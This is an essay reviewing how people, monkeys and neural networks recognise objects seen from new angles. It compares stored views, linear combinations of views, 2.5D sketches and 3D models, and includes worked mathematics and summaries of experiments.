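Alignment needs only a few points from the image, and Ullman thought finding them would be easier than dividing an object into all its parts. But he also listed finding them reliably as one of the method's two main problems. Curved objects make this harder because, as Jacobs and Basri point out, image features that correspond to fixed features of such an object can be hard to locate. For example, the outline of an apple comes from a different set of points on its skin each time the apple turns, so a point on the outline in one view has no matching point on the outline in the next.

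The other objection is that many objects have the same parts in the same arrangement and differ only in measurements. Ullman notes that a dog, a fox and a cat would probably get similar or identical part descriptions, and that people distinguish them by details such as the shape of the snout. Biederman answers that such cases are rare in daily life. A square table differs from a round one in a non-accidental property, and birdwatchers use small features of the same sort. Visitors to his office who had to tell apart two chairs of the same model always looked for a scratch or a stain instead of comparing the chairs' overall proportions.

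He is probably right that people avoid measuring when they can. But a scratch is a local mark that someone can use without any description of the chair's parts, so the example supports the stored-views account about as well as his own. He also makes exceptions for faces and for smooth blobs without distinct parts. He thinks people rely on metric detail for these and should have more trouble recognizing them after rotation.

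Bent paperclips are another exception. The clips in a set are all made of similar straight segments, so no geon distinguishes them, and Biederman expects people to have great trouble recognising them from new angles. Poor performance on rotated clips is therefore evidence against alignment and analysis by synthesis, which should both work from new angles once the clip's shape is known, but not against geons. So Biederman and Bar used objects made of two simple volumes, which can differ either in a geon or only in a measurement.

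## The intermediate account of recognition

The network that stored views at 0 and 120 degrees rejected the clip at 300 degrees, although those two views together determine the depth of every bend. A system can use those depths without calculating them. Ullman and Basri (1991), in *Recognition by Linear Combinations of Models*, showed how to calculate a new image of an object directly from the stored ones, by multiplying each by a number and adding the results. Like Ullman's alignment, their method ends by comparing a predicted image with the real one, but it doesn't start from a 3D model.

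This idea is one of two that fall between stored views and 3D models. The other is that a network recovers the depth of visible surfaces but nothing behind them.

### A new view as a weighted sum of two others

The proof assumes parallel projection, which means that an object's image doesn't shrink with distance. It also assumes that every point is visible in every view. Take a point at horizontal position $X$ and depth $Z$. The system has one view of it at 0 degrees and another after a turn of $\alpha$ about the vertical axis, and the new view comes after a turn of $\theta$. The point's horizontal positions in the three images are

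$$x_1 = X, \qquad x_2 = X\cos\alpha + Z\sin\alpha, \qquad x_3 = X\cos\theta + Z\sin\theta.$$

As before, the first two equations give the depth, $Z = (x_2 - x_1\cos\alpha)/\sin\alpha$. Putting this into the third and collecting terms gives

$$x_3 = \frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta)}{\sin\alpha}\,x_1 + \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\alpha}\,x_2.$$

Neither weight contains $X$ or $Z$, so the same two weights work for every point on the object. The heights don't change in this kind of turn.

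Suppose the stored views are at 0 and 30 degrees and the new one is at 60 degrees. The weights are then −1 and 1.732. A point with $X = 1$ and $Z = 2$ appears at 1 in the first view and at 1.866 in the second, so the formula gives $-1 + 1.732 \times 1.866 = 2.232$. Projecting the point directly gives $\cos 60^\circ + 2\sin 60^\circ$, which is also 2.232. The formula works as well for this view, 30 degrees past the last stored one, as it does for views between the two stored ones.

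The system doesn't know $\theta$, but it can find the weights from the image. Say that it has matched this point and one other, which appears at 2 and 1.232 in the stored views and at 0.134 in the new one. Then

$$a + 1.866\,b = 2.232, \qquad 2a + 1.232\,b = 0.134,$$

and the only solution is $a = -1$, $b = 1.732$. The system uses these weights to predict the clip's other six vertices, and rejects the clip if the vertices are somewhere else. For the view at 300 degrees that the earlier network rejected, the weights on the views at 0 and 120 degrees come out as 0 and −1. The missing view is just the 120-degree view flipped left to right.

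The eight horizontal positions in a view of a clip form one point in an eight-dimensional space. In *Linear Operator for Object Recognition*, Basri and Ullman prove that however a rigid object turns, shifts or changes size, its points stay within a flat four-dimensional part of the space. Poggio and Edelman's network scores a new image by its closeness to each stored view and adds up the scores. The linear method measures the image's distance from the flat space that passes through the stored views and extends beyond them. By Basri and Ullman's count, three views of a wire object are enough to cover all angles, while the network needs about sixty.

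They also show that a single layer of connections can test whether an image lies on the sheet, because a matrix that turns every stored view into a list of zeros also turns every weighted sum of those views into zeros. A trained network could therefore do this test without containing anything that looks like a 3D model.

### Conditions and limits

The stored views have to be far enough apart, or small measurement errors become large errors in the prediction. With views at 0 and 5 degrees, the weights for a view at 60 degrees are about −9.4 and 9.9, so a 1 mm error in a stored position becomes an error of nearly 1 cm. With views 60 degrees apart, neither weight ever exceeds 1.16. A system that uses the right method can therefore still extrapolate badly from a narrow range of views.

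Two views also leave the shape partly undetermined if the turn between them, $\alpha$, is unknown. Weights of 0 and 2, for example, reproduce the second view at twice its width, which no rotation of a rigid clip could produce. Ullman and Basri exclude such cases with an extra condition, which for turns about the vertical axis is $a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\alpha = 1$. In general, the system needs a third view to check rigidity. Without this check, it will sometimes accept a stretched or sheared version of the object, though Ullman and Basri consider such mistakes very unlikely among objects with five or more points.

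Perspective caused only small errors in the predictions, less than 3% for turns of up to 45 degrees with the camera only four object-lengths away. Shashua (1994), in *Algebraic Functions For Recognition*, later derived an exact relation for perspective images. It multiplies coordinates from different views together but still does not require calculating depths or camera positions.

Pairing up the points is harder, as it was for alignment. Ullman and Basri acknowledge that their method reduces recognition to this problem, which they don't solve. Self-occlusion is another difficulty, because a set of views covers only the points visible in all of them. A solid object therefore needs several sets, for example one for the front and one for the back. Curved objects also need more views because their outlines shift, which is a problem for alignment too.

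The method worked on photographs of two similar cars, a Volkswagen and a Saab. Each model consisted of the edges from three pictures, including one with the car turned about 30 degrees to the left and another with it turned about 30 degrees to the right. Weighted sums of these edges matched new photographs well, and the two cars were easy to tell apart. But all the new photographs showed the cars at angles between the stored ones, so the test didn't show that the method extrapolates on real objects.

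### Turns about a new axis

The example so far only has the clip turning about the vertical axis. Suppose it now tips forwards by an angle $\phi$. A point at height $Y$ moves to

$$y_3 = Y\cos\phi - Z\sin\phi.$$

Both stored views show the point at height $Y$. If the system combines heights only with heights, it can get multiples of $Y$ but never $Z$, so it fails. More views from rotations about the vertical axis don't help, because they all show the point at the same height. This version would fail even when the clip rolls within the image plane, which doesn't involve depth, because rolling mixes heights into horizontal positions.

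The depth is in the stored views, though, in the difference between the two horizontal positions. If the system may combine both kinds of coordinate, it can use

$$y_3 = \cos\phi\;y_1 + \frac{\sin\phi\cos\alpha}{\sin\alpha}\,x_1 - \frac{\sin\phi}{\sin\alpha}\,x_2.$$

If the earlier point has a height of 1 and we tip the clip by 30 degrees, the weights are 0.866, 0.866 and −1, and the predicted height is $0.866 + 0.866 - 1.866 = -0.134$. The direct calculation, $\cos 30^\circ - 2\sin 30^\circ$, gives the same number.

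Both versions are in the 1991 paper. The version that keeps the coordinates separate handles every rotation with three stored views, provided the views differ in the right way. Views that all come from turns about one axis don't work, and neither do a starting view, a turn about the horizontal axis and a turn about the vertical axis. Ullman and Basri made their model pictures of a cube by turning it 30 degrees about both axes, in one order for the second picture and in the opposite order for the third. The mixed version needs only two views, separated by any turn that isn't purely a roll.

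This matters because later researchers have drawn conclusions about mechanism from failures at a new axis. Siddiqui and colleagues write that a system that combines views linearly should generalise well along the axes in its training data. Their networks, trained on turns about the vertical axis, failed on the others, and the researchers took this as evidence against full 3D recognition and for something close to linear combination. But the failure is equally evidence against the mixed version, which would also have generalised to a new axis. Bülthoff and colleagues had already made this distinction in 1994, when they expected the mixed version to "generalize perfectly", like the schemes based on 3D models.

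The separate version fits the networks' failure at new axes, but it also predicts perfect extrapolation about the vertical axis, which the networks didn't achieve when their training views came from a narrow range. Siddiqui and colleagues noticed this problem. Together, the failures are evidence against both versions, and the networks' behavior looks more like blending nearby views.

### Whether linked views amount to a 3D model

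Ullman and Basri describe their method as using 2D views "rather than an explicit 3-D model". For a wire object, the difference is hard to define. Two views of a clip that differ by a turn about the vertical axis contain 24 different numbers: eight shared heights and eight horizontal positions from each view. A 3D model of the clip also has 24. The mixed version can produce a view of the clip from any direction, so it passes the test for a 3D model, which was whether a system could derive any view from what it stores.

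The difference between a 3D model and linked views is clearer for solid objects. A 3D model of a chair represents each point once, with the front and back in the same coordinate frame. Linked views of a chair come in several sets, and the system may be unable to relate points in different sets. It then couldn't compute the distance from the front legs to a screw in the back if no set contained both.

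### Depth without the hidden side

Marr's theory of vision included a stage called the 2.5D sketch, between the image and the 3D model. It records how far away each visible point of a surface is, which way the surface faces there, and where one surface ends and another begins. Like a depth map, it is viewer-centred and covers only the side in view, hence the "half".

A network might stop at this stage. Unlike a network with a 3D model, it would have no information about the hidden side and no link between the sketches it makes from different angles. No part of a bent paperclip is hidden, so its sketch contains all 24 numbers and only the link is missing. The hidden side matters a lot for solid objects. When a ball turns 30 degrees, about 83% of the surface that was in view stays in view. After 90 degrees half of it does, and after 180 degrees none does.

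El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, test separately whether a network's features record the depth and orientation of the visible surface and whether the features for one point stay the same when the camera moves. Many of the networks did well on the first test but badly on the second after large turns, which is what a 2.5D sketch without a link between views would produce. Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026), in *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, found that object detectors trained only on 2D labels also encode depth. Engineers who build 3D scenes from a single picture run into the same limit. *VolFill* (2026) describes earlier generative methods as unable to infer what lies beyond the visible surfaces.

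In *Revisiting Marr in Face*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for Marr's stages inside a network that processes faces. At three depths in the network, they attached a module that redrew the face from a depth map, surface colours, a viewing direction and lighting. In the lower layers, the depth map was flat. In the middle layers, it looked like a low-relief carving, with surfaces facing many directions but very little depth. Near the top, it had the full depth of a face.

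This result is suggestive, but the network learned by redrawing faces through a graphics program that already took depth as an input. A network trained only to name faces might not organise itself this way. The stage that Zhu and colleagues call 3D is also a depth map that leaves out the back of the head, so by the test used here it is still a 2.5D sketch, though a better one.

### What the accounts predict

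Turning a clip by $\theta$ gives the same point positions as turning its mirror image (the clip with every depth reversed) by $-\theta$. The views of both clips therefore lie on the same flat sheet, and the linear method cannot tell the clips apart, even with the check for rigidity.

No system that receives only point positions under parallel projection can tell an object from its mirror image. Ullman's theorem, which Knill and Ramirez-Herran (2007) revisit in *On Ullman's theorem in computer vision*, recovers shape from three such views of four points, but only up to a reflection. A 3D model or a 2.5D sketch can include other clues to handedness, such as shading or the slight differences between the two eyes' images, but the linear method can't because it works on lists of 2D coordinates.

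The table assumes a rigid object, a few training views about the vertical axis, and no local feature that identifies the object by itself. The visible-surfaces column describes a network that compares the sketches from two pictures without rotating either. The 3D-model column describes a system that has recovered the whole shape, as in alignment or analysis by synthesis. Predictions from geon descriptions differ because they depend on which parts are visible.

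| Test | Stored views, blended by closeness | Linear combination of views | Visible surfaces only | 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between trained views | Good if the trained views are close together, worst halfway between them | As good as on trained views | Good near a trained view | As good as on trained views |
| Beyond them, same axis | Errors rise with distance from the last trained view | As good, until hidden points appear | Errors rise with distance | As good |
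| About a new axis | Errors rise with distance | Fails if coordinates stay separate, succeeds if they mix | Errors rise with distance | As good |
| Object or its mirror image? | Confuses them whenever the mirror image looks like a stored view | Cannot tell them apart | Can tell them apart from similar angles only | Can tell them apart if the image shows depth and the model keeps handedness |
| Unfamiliar shape, seen once | Small turns only, unless it resembles a familiar shape | Fails, because it needs at least two matched views | Recovers the depth of the front but recognises it only after small turns | Succeeds if one picture is enough to work out the shape |

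The columns for stored views and visible surfaces are nearly the same in the first three rows. The two accounts would be hard to tell apart using recognition tests alone, which is one reason researchers also look at the features inside a network.

### The cruxes

Breuel concluded from his proof that comparing how well people and 3D-model systems can perform will never show which kind of system people are. The disagreement is therefore about where errors occur and what a network computes to reach its answer.

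- Does accuracy hold up beyond the trained range, about the same axis? If it does, the network isn't just blending nearby views. If it doesn't, and the training views were 30 degrees or more apart, that is evidence against linear combination as well as against a 3D model.
- Does a network trained on turns about one axis recognise objects turned about another? Success would leave a 3D model and the mixed linear method standing, and failure would count against both.
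- When a network's features record depth, are they linked across views? Depth in each picture separately supports only the 2.5D sketch. The link is what would let a network combine what it has seen from several sides.
- Does the network use the shape information that a probe finds? If researchers could remove that information and recognition stayed the same, the network would be relying on something else, such as stored views.
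- Can it tell an object from its mirror image after a turn in depth, when shading or overlap gives the depth away? This is a demanding test, but failure could simply mean that training taught the network to ignore handedness.
- Do linked views count as a 3D model? This is partly a question of words, but it becomes a practical one for hidden surfaces and for shapes seen only once. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report that networks trained to relate several views of a scene match human accuracy on shape without any built-in knowledge of objects. The result fits either description, and to choose between them one would have to ask such a network about a side of the object that none of its images showed.

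## What experiments on people and monkeys show

Researchers often judge how well a network perceives shape by comparing it with people, as Bonnen and colleagues did. Matching people would show that a network has a 3D model only if people use 3D models themselves, and psychologists still disagree about whether they do.

How well people recognise a rotated object depends heavily on the task. They can match two pictures of an object across almost any rotation if both are in view and they have enough time. But they often fail to recognise a wire shape they learned from one side once it is rotated by about 40 degrees.

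### Comparing two pictures

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in the classic experiment reported in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings of block figures. Each figure was an arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same figure, in orientations 0 to 180 degrees apart. In the other half, one figure was the mirror image of the other, so people could not tell them apart by finding a feature that only one had.

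When a pair showed the same object, people took about one second to respond if the orientations were the same and four to six seconds, depending on the person, if they were 180 degrees apart. The time rose linearly with the angle, by an average of about one second for every 60 degrees. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations within the picture plane. People answered incorrectly 3.2% of the time.

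The equal times for the two kinds of turn are the main evidence that people were working with a 3D shape. People using only flat images should have found the in-plane turns easier, because those don't involve depth. The rising times and few errors also fit someone turning a 3D model a little at a time. All eight participants said they imagined one figure turning until it lined up with the other.

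The experiment doesn't show that people do this when they recognise objects. Both drawings stayed in view, so nobody had to remember a shape. The mirror images forced people to judge handedness, which recognition rarely requires. The drawings also showed solid cubes in perspective, so a viewer could work out the depths from a single picture.

### What people turn in their minds

Participants may not have mentally rotated the whole figure. Shepard and Metzler's participants reported that they tried to rotate one end into place and then checked whether the free ends matched. Xu and Franconeri (2015), in *Capacity for Visual Features in Mental Rotation*, found that people who imagined a simple shape turning could keep only one feature attached to one part.

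People may not turn shapes smoothly either. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of block figures to 19 people in virtual reality and excluded four for atypical behaviour. In one version of the task, participants could turn one of the figures with a thumbstick. The figure vanished while it turned, so they couldn't watch for a match. They made an average of 1.05 turns per trial, each of about 73 degrees, and usually stopped within 45 degrees of the correct alignment. They then answered about as quickly as when the figures had started aligned.

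If a rough alignment is enough, people can't be comparing exact images. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that people describe a figure as a list of steps from cube to cube, using six directions relative to the viewer. For example, the three-segment wire from the earlier example might go "right, up, back". Successive quarter turns about the vertical axis change this to "back, up, left", "left, up, front" and "front, up, right". The mirror-image wire also has four descriptions, including "left, up, back", but none of them match the first wire's. A person would therefore need at most two quarter turns to find out whether two wires match.

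This code resembles Biederman's lists of parts, except that it keeps handedness. Khazoum and colleagues built a network that combines it with a 3D representation, which the network infers from one image and can rotate. The network reproduced people's accuracy and response times. But a code of six directions suits block figures unusually well because all their bends are right angles, and it would not suit a bent paperclip. Khazoum and colleagues also accept that people can mentally rotate shapes gradually. They cite a 1976 experiment in which Lynn Cooper asked people to imagine a shape turning at a steady speed and then showed them a test shape. People answered fastest when the test shape appeared at the angle the imagined shape should have reached by then.

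In *Mental object rotation based on two-dimensional visual representations* (2022), Stewart, Hartmann and colleagues proposed that people compare flat images. They asked 39 people to look at two views of a block figure, then adjust a second pair of views until the two pairs looked equally different. Someone who judged angles in 3D would have set the same angle every time, but people's settings varied a lot with the starting view. The researchers predicted these variations, without fitting anything to the data, from the average distance that the figure's visible points move in the image. Adding movement in depth to the calculation made the predictions slightly worse.

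I think this result says less about 3D shape than it might seem to.

 By the formula for a turn in depth, a point's shift in the image is

$$x' - x = z\sin\theta - x(1-\cos\theta).$$

The views in the experiment were about 19 degrees apart. When an object turns that far, a point 2 cm in front of or behind the axis shifts by 0.65 cm, while a point 2 cm to the side shifts by only 0.11 cm. The shift depends mostly on depth, so predicting it from a single picture requires already knowing the depths. Someone who can see both pictures can measure the shift directly by pairing up points. The participants could see both, so the experiment shows how different two views look to people but doesn't settle whether they also have a 3D model of the object in mind. Stewart and colleagues suggest that people simulate a turn and then "mentally render" the resulting flat images. They add that real objects offer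 depth cues that their pictures lacked.

Other findings count against a general-purpose 3D engine in the mind. Irvin Rock and his colleagues found that people couldn't imagine how a wire shape would look from another angle, even when told to try. A finger that points out of a picture seems to follow a viewer who walks past, but a real finger doesn't. In *For the mind's eye the world is two-dimensional*, Lobmaier, Mast and Hecht tested whether this illusion also affects imagined objects, and concluded that imagined objects are more like pictures. Negen (2025) confirmed that performance falls steadily with angle when people imagine an object turning, but follows a notched curve when they imagine moving around it. For an object on its own, the two produce the same view, so a system that calculated the view from a stored shape should perform the same way on both.

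### Infants and toddlers

Several studies report mental rotation in infants three or four months old, which would suggest that people are born with some ability to handle 3D shape. In a typical study, an infant watches a block figure swing back and forth through 240 degrees until losing interest. The infant then sees either the same figure or its mirror image turn through the remaining 120 degrees. If infants look longer at one than the other, the researchers infer that they have mentally rotated the familiar figure.

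*Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (Aubret and Triesch, 2025) tests whether a system that never rotates anything would pass the same test. Aubret and Triesch trained a network to give similar features to successive views in 219,188 videos, each filmed by a camera moving around an everyday object. They then compared the network's features for the new views with its features for the views it had already seen. They counted the figure as familiar if its closest match was better than the mirror image's.

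The network passed when the old and new views were no more than about 20 degrees apart, as they were in most of the infant studies. With larger gaps, the mirror image scored as more familiar than the figure itself. In a study with a gap of 54 degrees, nine-month-olds also switched and looked longer at the familiar figure. Comparing raw pixels gave a similar trend, so infants could be responding to how alike the pictures look.

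In another test, an experimenter covers a toy on a turntable, turns it and lifts the cover. Toddlers aged 14 to 16 months tend to look longer if the toy faces the wrong way. Aubret and Triesch's network could estimate the turn between two pictures of an everyday object in a few steps, which is enough to detect the wrong outcome. With block figures, it failed for turns of more than 10 degrees.

These results show that the infant and toddler data can be explained without mental rotation, although children might still be using it. The network also had more experience with objects than a small child has. On a version of the adult task, with one picture of each figure, it succeeded only when the figure was turned by less than about 50 degrees. Its score fell almost linearly as the angle grew (correlation −0.96). Shepard and Metzler found a linear relationship between angle and response time, which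 this network doesn't produce, but performance can clearly decline steadily with angle without any mental rotation.

### Recognising a learned wire

Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman designed their 1992 experiment to distinguish between the theories of recognition. People learned the shape of a bent wire by viewing it from two directions 75 degrees apart on a circle around it. The camera swung 15 degrees to either side of each direction so that the motion would reveal the wire's depth. People then saw still pictures, one at a time, and said whether each showed the learned wire or a similar one. Each picture was taken from between the two training directions, from elsewhere on the same circle, or from a circle at right angles to it.

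| Training directions | Between them | Beyond them, same circle | Circle at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a horizontal circle | 9.4% | 17.8% | 26.9% |
| On a vertical circle | 17.9% | 35.1% | 21.7% |

If people recognized objects using a 3D model or a linear combination of memorized views, they should do as well on views beyond the training directions as on views between them. With training views 75 degrees apart, neither weight in the linear combination exceeds 1.04, so small measurement errors would hardly grow. But people made about twice as many errors on views beyond the training directions as on views between them, which fits blending of nearby views better than either alternative.

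In the lower row, people trained on views along a vertical circle did worse further along that circle than at right angles to it. Closeness to the stored views doesn't explain this. Bülthoff and Edelman reproduced the result with Poggio and Edelman's network by giving horizontal and vertical differences unequal weights. They chose the weights to match the data, so this row is weaker support for the theory. People may just be better at turns about the vertical axis because they see more of them. Wallraven, Schwaninger and colleagues (2002) repeated the design with faces and also found strong effects of viewpoint.

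Lack of depth information can't fully explain why errors rise with angle. In a related experiment, people made errors on 14.0% of flat pictures and 8.1% of stereo pictures, which give each eye its own view. Errors rose with angle for both kinds of picture.

People may recover more 3D shape from ordinary objects than the wire experiments suggest. Rock found that people were guessing once real wire shapes had been turned by about 40 degrees. When Martha Farah and her colleagues filled in such wires with a smooth clay surface, so that they looked like potato chips, accuracy after the same turns was much higher. A surface gives more cues to depth and is more regular than a loose wire.

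Practice with an object doesn't seem to produce a model that works from every angle. Tarr taught people names for a few new objects made of cubes, each from one angle. At first, people took longer to name an object the further it was turned from the learned angle, at rates similar to those in mental rotation. After a lot of practice at several angles, they were equally fast at all of them. When Tarr showed the objects at new angles, naming times rose again with distance from the nearest practised angle. If people had built a single 3D model of each object, they should have been equally fast at the new angles.

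### Monkeys and their neurons

Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio ran similar tests on three rhesus monkeys, which needed about four months of training to learn the task for one class of objects. A monkey watched a target object swing 10 degrees to either side, then saw up to ten still pictures. It pressed one lever if a picture showed the target and another if it showed a different object of the same kind, such as another wire. The monkeys got no feedback during these tests, so they couldn't learn the answers from them.

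The monkeys could usually recognise the target up to about 40 degrees from the view they had learned, but the limits varied. For one wire, a monkey managed about 30 degrees in one direction and 60 in the other. For views further away, the monkeys pressed the lever for "something else" on most pictures of the target, taking it for a new object. They had the same difficulty with solid, blob-like objects, not just thin wires.

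The swing gave the monkeys enough information to do better. Its two extremes are 20 degrees apart, and a linear combination of those two views, with weights of about −2.2 and 2.7, would predict the view 60 degrees from the middle. A small error in a stored position would grow less than threefold, which should leave most wires recognisable. The monkeys apparently didn't combine the views this way.

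Monkeys combined views that were close enough together. Logothetis and Pauls reported in *Psychophysical and Physiological Evidence for Viewer-centered Object Representations in the Primate* (1995) that a monkey trained on two views of a wire object, 75 degrees apart, recognised more than 95% of the views between them. It made more errors when the training views were 120 degrees apart, and could not generalise across the gap at 160 degrees. After brief extra training on the view halfway between two that were 120 degrees apart, it recognised the object from every angle around the vertical axis. Performance between trained views was at least twice as good as the single-view results would predict if each view worked alone. This rules out the monkeys simply matching each image to the nearest memorised view, as a similar comparison did for Siddiqui and colleagues' networks.

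Logothetis and Pauls also recorded from 773 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. Monkeys need this area, on the underside of the brain, to recognise objects. Seventy-one of the neurons responded mainly to particular views of a wire that the monkey had learned, and fired less as the wire turned away from those views. One of them fired much less after a turn of only 12 degrees. For three wires, the researchers found several neurons that responded most to different views of the same wire. Another eight neurons responded to a wire from any angle. The researchers never found a neuron tuned to a view that the monkey consistently failed to recognise.

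The recorded neurons look very much like the units and output of Poggio and Edelman's network. A brain that builds 3D models would have roughly the same kinds of neurons, because it has to start from flat images and would need neurons that respond to views along the way. Recording alone can't show which neurons the monkey relies on. Training did affect what the neurons were selective for. In a monkey that had worked mostly with the blob-like objects, more neurons were selective for those than for wires.

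The monkeys had little or no difficulty with new angles when the target looked very different from the other objects. They recognised a model of the starship *Enterprise* from every angle the first time they saw it, and they had little trouble with wires that had a very sharp bend or a closed loop.

### When objects differ in their parts

Biederman and Gerhardstein made the same point about people in 1993. They added one distinctive geon to each of ten paperclip-like objects. People saw one of these objects and then picked it out from the others after it had been turned by up to 60 degrees. Response times barely rose with the angle, at a rate equivalent to 5,000 degrees per second. At that rate, a 60-degree turn would add about 12 milliseconds, compared with a second at Shepard and Metzler's rate.

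Tarr and Bülthoff objected that people who knew the target and had seen the small set of alternatives could look for its distinctive part. Biederman and Bar designed their one-shot test to answer this. A person saw a new two-part object for 0.4 seconds, then a mask for half a second. A second object then appeared for 0.3 seconds at another place on the screen, and the person said whether it was the same. If it differed, one part (or the way the two parts joined) had changed, either in a non-accidental property or only in a measurement. The researchers chose the changes so that people noticed both kinds equally often when the objects had the same orientation.

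The experimenters then turned the second object by 57 degrees on average. People missed only 3.3 percentage points more of the non-accidental changes, but 46.2 points more of the changes in measurement, missing 59.5% of them in total. Although that is worse than guessing, people still had a limited ability to tell these pairs from identical ones. Across all the trials in that condition, they answered "same" for 89% of the turned pairs that were the same and for 65% of those in which a measurement had changed.

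The result supports geons over a network that compares measurements, but it is also a problem for a full 3D model, because a system that had recovered the object's exact shape would have detected the change in measurement after the turn. However, people had only one brief look at a single view, which may not be enough to recover exact depths.

Tarr and his colleagues replied with several experiments. In *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition*, larger turns made people slower and less accurate at both matching and naming. In other experiments, with single geons, Tarr's group found rates of about 750 to 3,600 degrees per second, so a 90-degree turn added 25 to 120 milliseconds. Biederman and Bar think that these small effects come from the method. Some views nearly hid the distinguishing feature, and some pictures appeared too briefly. Unturned objects also reappeared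 in exactly the same place, so people could answer by noticing that the screen hadn't changed, which made those trials unusually easy. Biederman and Bar point out that the first 30 degrees had a larger effect than the step from 60 to 90 degrees, whereas gradual rotation should have made the two effects equal.

Tarr's group also compared sensitivity, or $d'$, for bracelets with different numbers of geons. A $d'$ of 0 means guessing, and a $d'$ of about 3 means answering 93% of simple yes-or-no questions correctly. After a 90-degree turn, $d'$ was about 0.5 for plain paperclips and 3.0 for bracelets with one distinctive geon, but only 2.0 for bracelets with five. Tarr's group argued that extra parts should help if people store lists of parts. Biederman and Bar replied that five parts in a row are hard to describe in geon terms, because each part is simply beside the next.

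By this point the disagreement was fairly narrow. Both sides accepted that plain paperclips are very hard to recognise after they are rotated and that a distinctive part helps a lot, and neither defended a complete 3D model. They disagreed about whether the remaining delay of a few dozen milliseconds comes from stored views or from the experiments themselves.

### The ideal-observer argument

The best evidence that people use some 3D information comes from Zili Liu, David Knill and Daniel Kersten (1995). They calculated how well an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of certain information, could do by matching flat views. They then checked whether people did better.

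People learned a thick wire object from 11 views. They then saw pairs of views in which the researchers had randomly distorted the object, and chose the one that matched it better. The ideal observer had the same 11 views as flat templates, which it could rotate within the image plane. The usual way to compare the two is statistical efficiency,

$$E = \left(\frac{d'_{\text{human}}}{d'_{\text{ideal}}}\right)^2,$$

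which can't be more than 100% if people have only the information that the ideal observer has. For new views, it was more than 100%. People must therefore have been using something beyond separate flat templates. They were still far from perfect, with an efficiency of at most about 20% relative to all the information in the pictures, including the 3D shape.

This argument is strong because it covers every system of that kind, including ones nobody has built. The ideal observer adds up bell curves around the stored views, much as Poggio and Edelman's network does when all its weights are equal, so that simplest version of the network can't explain people's results. Liu and Kersten later also let the ideal observer stretch and shear its templates. People were more efficient relative to this observer on new views than on learned ones, which again suggests they used some 3D structure.

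Both programs compare the new image with each stored view separately, so the argument doesn't exclude a linear combination of views, which gets its extra information from pairs of views. It also doesn't exclude stored views with some depth attached, which Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr proposed. Their theory may be the best fit to all of these experiments, because it allows people to outperform flat templates and still do worse as an object turns away from a familiar view.

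### What a human-like profile would show about a network

If a network made the same errors as people on Bülthoff and Edelman's wires, with few errors on views between the training views and more on views beyond them, this would be evidence against a complete 3D model in the network, for the same reasons that it is evidence against one in people. A program that recovered the exact shape of each wire would do better than people and make errors on different views.

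Two systems can have the same average accuracy while failing on different views, so a useful comparison has to be made view by view and should include response time if possible. In some tasks, people respond more slowly the further an object is turned, and they are worse at recognizing unusual poses when they see them only briefly. Most image networks do the same amount of computation for every picture, so they have no obvious equivalent of a response time.

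People's performance also varies between tasks. They make few errors on block figures even after a 180-degree turn, if both pictures are in view. They fail to recognize wire shapes from memory after a turn of about 40 degrees, but a turn hardly affects their performance if the objects have distinctive parts. A network that showed all three patterns with the same weights would be much more like a person than one that matched only one, although we still wouldn't know what either of them stores.

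An experiment on the dispute between Biederman and Tarr would be most informative if it used new objects turned by 90 to 135 degrees, with all their parts still visible. If people rely on stored views, they should be much slower or less accurate after these turns, whereas if they rely on geons, the turns should make almost no difference. The pictures would have to change position on every trial and stay on screen long enough for people to see the parts clearly.

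An experiment could test whether people build a 3D model of an object or only link views of it. Participants would learn the front and back of a solid object from views that share only a few points, then judge the distance between a point on the front and a point on the back that never appeared in the same view. Only someone who had joined the views into a single shape could answer.

Researchers could silence the neurons in a monkey that are tuned to one view of a wire. If the monkey recognises the wire by blending memorized views, it should do worse around the silenced view and normally elsewhere. If those neurons only feed into a 3D model that the monkey has already built, it should have trouble with the silenced view but still recognise the wire from other angles, including those that blending could cover only by interpolating from the silenced view.

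## Do networks recognise objects at rotations they were not trained on?

Researchers can choose every image a network is trained on, which they can't do for a person or a monkey. Siddiqui and colleagues used this control to test networks on views for which the accounts predict different results. Their networks recognised paperclips well at angles between the trained ones, poorly at angles beyond them, and worst when the clips were rotated about an axis not used in training. Most experiments with aeroplanes, cars and block figures gave similar results. A few large models now do well on familiar objects in unusual poses, though it isn't clear why.

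### Paperclips and chairs

The program that generated the clips placed each vertex at random near the previous one and threw out clips with very sharp bends or overlapping wires. It then rendered each clip at every degree of a full turn about each of three axes, and in 10-degree steps about each pair of axes, for about 50 million pictures in all. Each clip was its own class, so with 10,000 clips random guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. The researchers did the same with 3D models of chairs, starting each chair in a random orientation and removing its textures so a network had to rely on shape.

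The main network, an image classifier called ResNet-18, learned each object from 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 evenly spaced views about the vertical axis. With one or two views, it was accurate only near those views. With three or more, it was much more accurate between them than the researchers predicted for a network that only looks up the nearest trained view. But even with 12 views of each of 10,000 clips, it failed when a clip tipped forwards or rolled within the image plane. The pattern was the same for chairs and for two other network designs, except that one of those designs failed to learn the task with 1,000 clips.

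The failures don't seem to come from the difficulty of seeing thin wires. The results hardly changed when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the pictures with only the vertex positions, given either as dots on an image or as separate lists of horizontal positions and heights. But the lists don't record which height belongs to which horizontal position, so they are a poor test of any method that needs matched points.

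When all the training views came from within 30 degrees of the front, accuracy outside that range also stayed low, even with 21 views. The outermost views were 60 degrees apart, far enough that recognition by linearly combining views could have worked outside that range.

### What the baseline rules out

Siddiqui and colleagues argue against view matching because their networks beat the replicated single-view curve, but a system that sums views would beat it too. They also measured the curve in a network that had seen one picture of each clip, then compared it with networks that had seen up to 12 times as many. The extra pictures could have taught those networks features that tolerate larger rotations, and a nearest-view system using those features might also beat the curve.

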